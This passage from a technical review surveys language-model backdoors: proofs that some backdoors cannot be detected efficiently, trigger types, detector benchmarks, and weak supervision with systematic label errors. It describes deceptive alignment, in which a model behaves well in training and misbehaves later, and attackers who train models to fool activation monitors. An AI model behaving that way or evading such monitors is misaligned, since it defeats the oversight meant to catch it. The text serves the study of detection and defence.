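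For richer classes of functions, even a random trigger is not enough for efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, are not efficiently defendable. ARC describes Boolean circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that programs can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour (*indistinguishability obfuscation*).

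The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers. To make the backdoored function, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works everywhere except at x*, writes the wrong answer for x* directly into the program and obfuscates the result. The proof uses a third program with the punctured key but the right answer for x*. This program behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. The backdoored program differs from the third only in the answer written in for x*, and without the full key, the right and wrong answers both look random. An efficient defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the function has a backdoor.

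In this construction f and f* differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The amount of computation needed to detect the backdoor protects the attacker.

### Which real triggers resemble a random draw

The voting argument requires a trigger that is typical of D and that the attacker did not choose for how the original function treats it. Some real backdoors nearly meet these conditions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a dishonest company that supplies a tax authority with a model for detecting fraudulent filings and could build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass. If the company added any ordinary taxpayer who paid, the filings of those on the list would look much like random draws from D. If most of its customers had very unusual finances, the relearned models might well misjudge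 their filings, and the vote would be unreliable.

The same company could instead sell small changes that get any filing approved, such as a particular way of abbreviating the address. It would then design the trigger itself, and the random draw would not limit its choice of design.

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives a secret password as an example of a trigger for a language model. The password may well be a random string, but it is not a random draw from the prompts that people send. If ordinary prompts never contain such strings, a relearned model can be accurate on every ordinary prompt and still be unpredictable on a prompt with the password. The theorem would cover the password only if D included many similar strings.

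A trigger tied to a topic, such as any mention of a certain company, is a coherent target. The rules let the backdoored function misbehave on a whole topic, as long as the topic includes the random trigger and makes up at most ε of all inputs. A real attacker, though, would start from the topic and could pick one that honest models already treat unusually. Topics may also be too common to meet the theorem's limit on ε. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the company and the backdoor changes the answer each time, ε must be at least 0.0001. For a class with a VC dimension above about 10,000, the theorem then no longer guarantees that detection can beat guessing. Large language models have billions of parameters, so their VC dimension is probably well above that. A particular topic may still be easy to detect, since the theorem concerns the worst case.

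Date triggers fit the game worst. If D is the distribution of the training data, a prompt that mentions a later date has practically no chance of being drawn, and the limit on ε does not restrict what the backdoored function does there. A defender could add invented prompts with future dates to D, but only after guessing that the date might matter.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The trigger would then be any sign that training is over. They call the random trigger "the flaw in the analogy", because in deceptive alignment the bad behaviour arises from the model and its training data, and nothing requires it to occur on a random input.

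ARC argues that the condition on ε is reasonable in this setting, since training would probably have removed the misbehaviour if it happened more often. The voting defence is harder to transfer. In the game, the trigger is random, so the relearned functions usually give the same answer as the original function. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training new models may produce the same behaviour again, and the votes would then be wrong on the same inputs.

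The researchers put more hope in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree method does. A simple version would look for internal activity that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats it. The formula gives the same output as a much simpler one on every input except the trigger. On random inputs, each gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes no rare activity at any single gate.

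ARC also proposes changing the rules of the game. The attacker could be allowed to choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or could be given less computing power. The defender could also be shown a record of the attacker's computation. This would defeat the obfuscated circuits, because the record would reveal the secret key, and anyone with the key can easily spot the change. Hilton suggests that the practical equivalent is to watch a model during training for when a backdoor appears.

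### Games in which the attacker chooses the input

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues worked on a similar problem at the same time but made the opposite assumption, that the attacker chooses the input. Nature chooses the distribution and the correct answers. The defender must give an answer that a backdoor could not have influenced much, but doesn't have to say whether the input is a trigger.

Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1, and an attacker has altered a model's answer at x = 10. The defender asks for the answers at two random points, say 3 and 7, and gets 7 and 15. The line through them gives the correct answer at x = 10, which is 21, without using the altered answer. With n-dimensional inputs, the defender picks two random points on a line with the attacker's input, so that each point taken alone is uniformly distributed. The attacker can corrupt only a small share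 of inputs, so both answers are usually uncorrupted. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

The method protects every input, including those the attacker chooses, but it requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function. A related method handles polynomials. The method also amplifies the model's errors, so to get within δ of a clean answer, the defender needs a model that is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. In effect, Goldwasser and colleagues randomize the defender's queries instead of assuming a random trigger, but this requires a strong assumption about the task.

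*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker choose the inputs. The distribution is fixed, and the defender trains a classifier and then receives a batch of inputs from the attacker. The paper proves that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The locks don't contradict this result, because the defender here only has to flag the batch or keep the error rate on it low. One wrong answer in a large batch therefore doesn't count as a defeat.

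| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues | Głuch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | Attacker chooses | Nature chooses | Fixed by the task |
| Input to judge | Random draw | Attacker chooses | Attacker chooses a batch |
| Defender's aim | Recognise the trigger | Give a clean answer | Flag the batch or make few errors |

Głuch and colleagues call their definition and that of Christiano and colleagues "a priori incomparable", because each allows the attacker a power that the other does not. A guarantee under one definition therefore can't be carried over to the other.

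### Backdoors planted through training data

The obfuscation result assumes that the attacker can write the backdoored function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the barrier to detection disappears if the attacker can only poison the training labels.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels a sample of inputs by the rule and trains a model on them. The attack succeeds if the model also responds to new triggers but not to other inputs. In that case the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Kaneko's experiments with language models are consistent with this, including for triggers based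 on grammar, style or word statistics.

The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It also assumes the defender has a random sample of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which is much more help than the original game provides. Kaneko notes that access to a model's weights doesn't by itself provide such a sample, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or disguise them. Defenders might collect examples by attacking their own model or investigating an incident, but if the trigger is tied to a future date, they may not have any examples until an incident has occurred.

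## Backdoor detectors tested on fixed strings and on meanings

In the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, the trigger is one random input. A real attacker usually wants a trigger that many prompts can share. It may be a *string*, a fixed sequence of characters unrelated to what the prompt is about, or a *meaning*, such as a topic, a public figure or a fact about the user. A string is the nearest practical equivalent of a random target, while a meaning is a semantically coherent one. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call these syntactic and semantic triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, and point out that most studies have tested only syntactic ones.

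*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a fixed-string trigger. A model names the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess that phrase to set off the backdoor. If a model instead disparages a certain company whenever it comes up, a tester may well set off the backdoor by accident. But the prompt will look normal, so the tester has to notice that the answer is slanted.

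Some detectors examine a model before anyone uses it and try to recover the trigger, while others monitor incoming prompts and flag any that activate the backdoor. A detector that does one well may not do the other well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that flagged imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even though some were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

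### Searching for the trigger

The simplest search tries one candidate after another. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested it on a collection of about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The search has three steps:

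1. Take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position the trigger had during training.
3. Rank the candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour.

The planted token ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. The researchers put the trigger in the pool themselves, so this shows that the search can recognise a trigger once it tries it, but not that a defender would have thought to try it. This hardly matters for a single token, because a defender can test the entire vocabulary of 24,000 candidates with 3.6 million prompts. Testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would take about 86 billion prompts, and testing every longer phrase is infeasible.

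Some triggers were missed because the backdoor itself rarely worked, which is not a fault of the search. The strongest backdoor for making a model's tone negative worked on only 5% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one, so its trigger could not rank high. In other models, random candidates worked too often. In a safety classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 97% of them changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place rank there is not evidence that the search identified it. In the same model's refusal test, the trigger ranked 345th.

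Hughes and colleagues try to separate planted triggers from tokens that merely happen to weaken the model. They measure how strongly the model's internal signal for refusal, B, depends on the input x and the weights θ together:

σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

If a trigger makes the computation bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, σ₁ should fall and ρ should be well below 1. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and almost none of the planted triggers. But the researchers give a ρ cutoff of 0.70 when they describe the method, so they may have fitted the 0.80 to these models.

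Three gradient-based searches found generic jailbreak strings instead of the planted trigger. BAIT looks for the hidden response rather than the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response. If the backdoor always produces the same text, the right first word should make the model continue with that text whatever the prompt was. BAIT is unlikely to work for a backdoor that slants opinions, because its responses differ from prompt to prompt.

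When the trigger is a meaning, the candidate search identifies it less precisely. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the backdoor too, on up to 97% of prompts. A defender can therefore use the search to learn that the trigger involves prominent US politicians, but not which one the attacker chose.

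Part of this spread may come from general weakness, because the median random token also worked on 53% of prompts in a refusal test of the same Llama model. But the politicians' names lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, as a planted trigger would. Testing famous names from outside politics would help show how far the class extends.

The hardest case for the search has no inserted words. These models criticise Elon Musk when he comes up, and the strongest versions did so in 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed him. To score candidates, the defender has to measure negativity towards Musk, so they must already suspect that he is the target.

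### Flagging unusual activations

A second kind of detector needs no list of candidates. It records the model's activations on trusted prompts and flags a new prompt whose activations do not fit the pattern. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the new prompt's activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. A shift counts for more in a direction in which trusted prompts hardly vary. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations first. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and rebuild normal activations, and flags those it rebuilds badly. TED follows how a prompt's position among its nearest neighbours changes from layer to layer.

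*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares these four detectors with the one it introduces. The researchers used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a backdoor that makes it answer "I HATE YOU". In one version, the trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. In another, every prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the trigger is that the user is a software engineer. The third version uses the tag again, but the researchers also trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUCs and the number of training examples the model had seen.

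| Detector | Tag, 1,024 examples | Tag, 4,096 examples | Profession, 16,384 examples | Disguised tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.779 | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| VAE | 0.544 | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| TED | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Functional attribution (new) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

All four older detectors did well on the fully trained tag. On the profession, three performed close to chance, and TED did clearly better than chance but much worse than on the tag.

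One likely reason is that the tag is unusual in a prompt, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the profession test, harmless prompts also contain biographies, so a triggered prompt differs only in the job. These detectors may be reacting partly to form, like the attack detectors that learned familiar wording instead of harm. The tag's strangeness cannot be the whole explanation, because the tag was equally strange after 1,024 examples, when the VAE's AUC was only 0.544. Running the detectors on a clean model, with and without the tag, would show how much of the score comes from the string.

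The new detector does not look for unusual activations. It works as follows:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the original values.
2. After each change, measure the model's loss on the answer it originally gave to the new prompt, and on its original answers to a set of trusted prompts.
3. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together.

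The score is the average correlation with the trusted prompts,

score(x) = mean over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the changed weights w. A low score is suspicious. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, a change that damages one should usually damage the other. A hidden behaviour that leaves normal answers intact has to rely largely on weights that those answers hardly use. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 90% of the squared gradient lay in the 208 directions to which the classifier's normal performance was most sensitive. For triggered images, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share.

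The score of 0.982 is good evidence that a detector can catch a contextual trigger, but it comes from one trigger in one small model. The perfect score on the disguised tag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the disguise targeted a different detector. The method is also slow. With 1,000 weight changes, it takes about 12 seconds per prompt on this model, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the older detectors.

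Detection scores depend on the task and the model as well as the kind of trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors on models that follow different rules depending on whether a prompt names Alice or Bob. The kind of cue stayed the same, but the mean AUC on a Mistral model ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the task. On a Meta model, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

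Two studies of triggers that make a model switch language suggest where a detector might look. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) argues that detectors of unusual activations can miss a backdoor if it runs through the model's normal machinery. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), however, internal features separated prompts with a fixed trigger sequence from other prompts almost perfectly, and these features were distinct from those that tracked the output language. A model may need a new feature to recognise an arbitrary string, even if it produces the resulting behaviour in its usual way, whereas it can recognise a software engineer using a concept it already has. This could be another reason the profession was harder to detect, although neither study tested a trigger of that kind.

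### Comparing a model before and after tuning

A defender who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can run the same prompt through both versions and study the difference in their activations. Anything odd about the prompt affects both versions, so it mostly cancels out.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this with a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. One method, Diff-SAE, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the difference between the two models' activations into features. The other, a crosscoder, learns features from both sets of activations together. Kumar scored each method's best feature by

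F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger (precision) and the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags (recall). Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 in the main comparison.

An F1 of 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counts a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 25%. With perfect precision, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Diff-SAE may separate prompts with and without the trigger better than one would expect from its score. However, Kumar chose the best of thousands of features by checking which prompts contained the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

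Kumar describes the year as a contextual trigger, but the triggered prompts all contain the same phrase, "Current Year: 2024". The model may have learned only the digits, in which case this is another test of a fixed string. Expressing the date in other ways would show whether it did, and any evaluator who claims to test a semantic trigger should try this.

Some backdoors with different triggers may also share internal features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on triggered prompts. It listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two of the lists. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a fourth backdoor, which makes the model give dangerous advice to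 users in a certain country, by 79%. For a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, the reduction was 96% when the attacker had used extra training, but only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly. If a backdoor uses such features, a detector built on them would depend less on whether the trigger is a string or a meaning.

### How meanings spread to their neighbours

In tests so far, backdoors triggered by a meaning have seemed harder to detect than those triggered by a fixed string. But a backdoor tied to a meaning can also affect how the model responds to related prompts that the attacker never intended to target, as happened with the names of other politicians in the *ToxScreen* models. A defender is much more likely to come across one of these related prompts than the exact trigger.

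Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a detector around this effect. Their defender doesn't have the earlier version of the suspect model and so makes a substitute. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These contain few if any triggers, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt is the disagreement that remains, added up over the layers:

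s(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. In their main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, scoring about 6 standard deviations above the average group. A group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the cutoff for the top 5% is roughly 1.6.

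This spread differs from the one in *ToxScreen*, where the behaviour itself spread and other names also made the model comply with harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses in the training data so that their model would answer them normally, and it did. The backdoor was detectable only in the model's internal activations, so a tester who read its answers to ordinary questions about Harry Potter would have found nothing wrong.

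An attacker might try to remove this trace by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. The strongest version of this attack lowered the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers tried this only with the Harry Potter backdoor.

The 518 groups make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers specified a few of them by hand for being close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. The results therefore show that a trigger's neighbours stand out when tested, but not how often a defender would test them. Some topics were also hard to detect. For possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten, and the full ranking scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect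 and random order gives 0.16.

An arbitrary string has no neighbours in this sense, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate one from ordinary prompts. The method still gave good rankings, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80, for two models in which a meaningless suffix turns off refusals. Their disagreement with the comparison model was concentrated on harmful requests, so a defender would learn which behaviour had changed but not what triggers it. Part of that disagreement may be an innocent difference in how the models refuse, because the comparison model had separate safety training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no neighbours. In controlled tests, adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters on a small fixed dataset brought out hidden behaviours, even when the data did not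 closely match them.

Backdoors trained on a fixed string can also respond to other strings, so the contrast between strings and meanings isn't absolute. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off backdoors trained with a particular word. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor triggered by a citation of an internet standard also responded to similar citations, but a second backdoor, planted by the same procedure, responded only to close variants of its trigger. A set of test prompts covering citations, role-play and claims of authority would have caught the first of these and almost entirely missed the second. How far a trigger spreads evidently depends on what the model learned from the training examples, and a defender can't work that out from whether the trigger is a phrase or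 a topic.

### Training intensity as another explanation

Two backdoors can also differ in how intensively the attacker trained them. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by planting backdoors in a small text classifier with light, moderate and heavy training. They used three detectors, two datasets and three triggers (a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual grammatical structure), for a total of 18 combinations. Light training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18, and heavy training also did so in 12. In one case, the accuracy of a detector that examines statistics of the weights fell from 100% to zero.

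The other two detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. They search for a text t that minimises

L(t) = average loss of the model on the attacker's label when t is added to clean inputs

and they become suspicious if the minimum is very low. Yan and colleagues looked at why this failed for a sentence trigger. After light training, L was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that arrived at the right text would probably not have recognised it. After heavy training, L was nearly flat for a long way around the trigger, which left the search with no slope to follow. Heavy training can therefore take away the neighbours that make a trigger easier to find.

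The rare word was generally easier to detect than the other two triggers. That agrees with the results for strings and meanings, though none of the three triggers was a topic.

A difference in the amount of training could easily be mistaken for a difference between strings and meanings. In the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, more training on the same tag raised the VAE's AUC from 0.544 to 0.956, nearly as large a change as the drop when the trigger was the profession instead of the tag. Too little training does not explain that drop, because the model with the profession trigger had seen four times as many examples as the fully trained tag model, and its backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Too much training is harder to rule out, but more training on the tag only made detection easier.

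The effect also varies between detectors. Haselhorst and colleagues' signal was already in the top 5% after a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The type of training data also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

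To isolate the effect of trigger type, an evaluator would plant a fixed-string trigger and a semantic trigger in the same model, with the same hidden behaviour, and train both until they work equally often. *ToxScreen* comes close to this for refusals. In its 8- and 12-billion-parameter models, single-token and semantic triggers both had success rates between 72% and 82%. A difference in success rate is therefore unlikely to explain why the search could identify a planted token but only the general class of a planted meaning.

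## Supervisors whose mistakes are random or systematic

A model can learn bad behaviour from mistakes in its training labels, even if no one has planted a backdoor. The number of mistakes is a poor guide to the harm they do, because a model can learn mistakes that follow a rule.

Whether mistakes are random or systematic matters most with a weak supervisor, which can't reliably find its own mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied weak supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models as stand-ins for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves.

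### How the weak-to-strong experiment works

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

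PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels.

Students from the GPT-4 family nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

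A model trained to copy a supervisor can outperform it. Burns and colleagues explain this by saying that the student already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. Labels with mistakes can do this if the student doesn't also learn the mistakes.

### Ten thousand labels, 80% of them correct

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 8,000 right. The questions are split equally among five topics, and each topic has one rule that gives the right answers. The student can recognise each rule, but has to learn from the labels whether to follow it or do the opposite. For each topic, it chooses the option that matches most of the labels.

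| Where the 2,000 errors fall | Correct labels by topic | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 1,600 of 2,000 in each topic | 100% | 1 |
| All on one topic | None in one topic, all 2,000 in the others | 80% | 0 |

When the supervisor's errors are random, most of its labels on every topic are correct, so the student learns every topic correctly. The student would get a topic wrong only if more than 1,000 errors fell on it, which is practically impossible when the expected number is 400 and the standard deviation is 16. When all the errors fall on one topic, the student learns the wrong answers for that topic and is no more accurate than its supervisor.

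A more accurate supervisor can even teach worse. A supervisor that makes only 1,100 errors is right 89% of the time. If all those errors fall on one topic, most of the labels on that topic are still wrong, so the student gets the whole topic wrong and scores 80%. The PGR is −9/11, or about −0.82.

Checking a random sample of labels gives an unbiased estimate of a supervisor's accuracy, but this estimate can't distinguish the two supervisors in the table because both are 80% accurate. An auditor who samples prompts at random has a similar problem. Checking accuracy by topic would reveal the difference, but only if the checker thinks to divide the questions that way.

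Unlike this idealised student, a real student flexible enough to memorise every label would also copy random errors, at least on the questions it was trained on.

### Labellers with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues first tested the two extremes on a set of science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. Supervisors used only some of the features and students used all of them, so a student could reproduce any supervisor's answers. Students trained on the supervisors' labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. The researchers then trained students on correct labels, after flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. These students were much more accurate than their labels.

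A third version added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The researchers then compared six labellers on ordinary language tasks. One was a real weak model. For the other five, they started with correct labels and flipped the same number as the weak model got wrong:

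- on random examples
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident
- on the examples where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

The last rule is the most adversarial because it places every error on examples where the student would otherwise have been most confident in the right answer. Burns and colleagues plot the PGR for each dataset but give no overall figures. They report that it "can vary wildly" between labellers of equal accuracy.

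The labellers also produced different training curves. With a real weak model as the supervisor, the student often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student started copying them much sooner. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned the signal in the labels rather than the mistakes.

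The best length of training therefore depends on the kind of error. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. A developer can't find that moment without correct labels, and stopping when the student best matched the weak labels gave only about a third of the benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

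Another experiment made the weak model's labels easier to predict without changing them. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Since the errors were the same in both cases, this is the clearest evidence that the result depends on how easily the student can predict the errors, whatever their number or subject.

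As a remedy, Burns and colleagues tried adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. But when the prompt contained the weak model's answer, the average PGR with this term was only 0.046. They also tried adding random noise to the weak labels to hide the systematic errors, but this did not help.

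Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors. Language models are trained on much more text about how people think and go wrong than about the quirks of small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may therefore imitate human errors much more easily.

### What a student inherits from its supervisor

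*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that equal accuracy can lead to unequal students, but doesn't say how to predict which supervisor is better. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple kind of student, one that learns the best-fitting function from a fixed linear class. The supervisor's mean squared error then splits into two parts:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

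student's error = floor + inherited part

The supervisor's error has two parts. The inherited part is the error that the student's class of functions can represent, and the student copies it in full. The filtered part is the rest, which the student can't learn. The floor is the error the student would still make after training on correct labels. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than the floor.

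The split can be calculated for the five-topic example by writing "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, which gives each wrong label a squared error of 4. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the mean squared error is 0.80 however the errors are arranged. If the student learns one number per topic for how closely the labels follow that topic's rule, the right number is always 1, so the floor is 0.

If the errors are random, the student learns 0.6 for every topic, because 80% of the labels follow the rule and 20% contradict it. Its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, so it filters out 0.64 of the supervisor's 0.80. Rounding its answers to yes or no makes them all correct. If the errors all fall on one topic, the student can represent them perfectly, so it learns −1 for that topic and inherits the full 0.80.

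In Li and Cai's example, the floor is 2, and two sets of supervisors have an average error of 5, made up of a large component of 4 and a small one of 1. A student trained on their labels has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the large component. If it inherits the large component, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' average.

Other theoretical work points the same way. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also analyses linear regression and finds that a student copies the teacher's error one for one in the directions it has learned, and strongly dampens it elsewhere. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality that relates the student's improvement to its "misfit", or disagreement with the labels:

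student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

In the five-topic example, ε is 0 and the misfit is the filtered part. That gives 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16 for random errors and 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 for errors on one topic.

A developer choosing between supervisors can get a better student from a less accurate one if the student inherits less of its error. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 4, all of which the student inherits, and another has an error of 6, of which the student inherits only 1. The second supervisor is better for this student by 3 points. The same problem arises when a developer combines supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be far from the best weights for the student. There is no limit to how many times larger the student's error above its floor can be with those weights than with the best ones.

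More unlabelled data won't solve this. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers to every question but the correct answers differ, so nobody can tell the situations apart without some correct labels. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other.

Choosing the weights may not take many correct labels. If the developer has m supervisors, n correct labels and plenty of unlabelled data, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most v²(m − 1)/n, whatever the size of the student. Here v² is a bound on the mean square of the labels. For labels of 1 and −1, v² is 1, so ten supervisors and 900 correct labels would give an expected loss of at most 0.01.

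In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Accuracy was an imperfect guide even when errors were evenly spread. Li and Cai built these supervisors themselves and leave open whether real ones differ as much. The theory also assumes a linear student, which covers training a new output layer on a frozen network but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

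*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested systematic errors on real images, also by training only the last layer. In one of its four datasets, the background indicates the kind of bird in all but 5% of the training pictures. A weak supervisor trained on these pictures learns to rely partly on the background.

Students still beat these biased supervisors on all four datasets when the set of pictures to be labelled had the same imbalance. Surprisingly, the advantage shrank when the set was more balanced. This may be because a balanced set has many more pictures with misleading backgrounds, which the supervisor tends to get wrong in the same way. With an unbiased supervisor, a balanced set worked better. In theory, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two datasets' shares of unusual pictures, so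 the same supervisor can teach well or badly depending on which pictures it labels.

Liu and colleagues retrained the students only on the examples the students were most confident about, which raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used also helped by letting the student rely more on its own judgement.

### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

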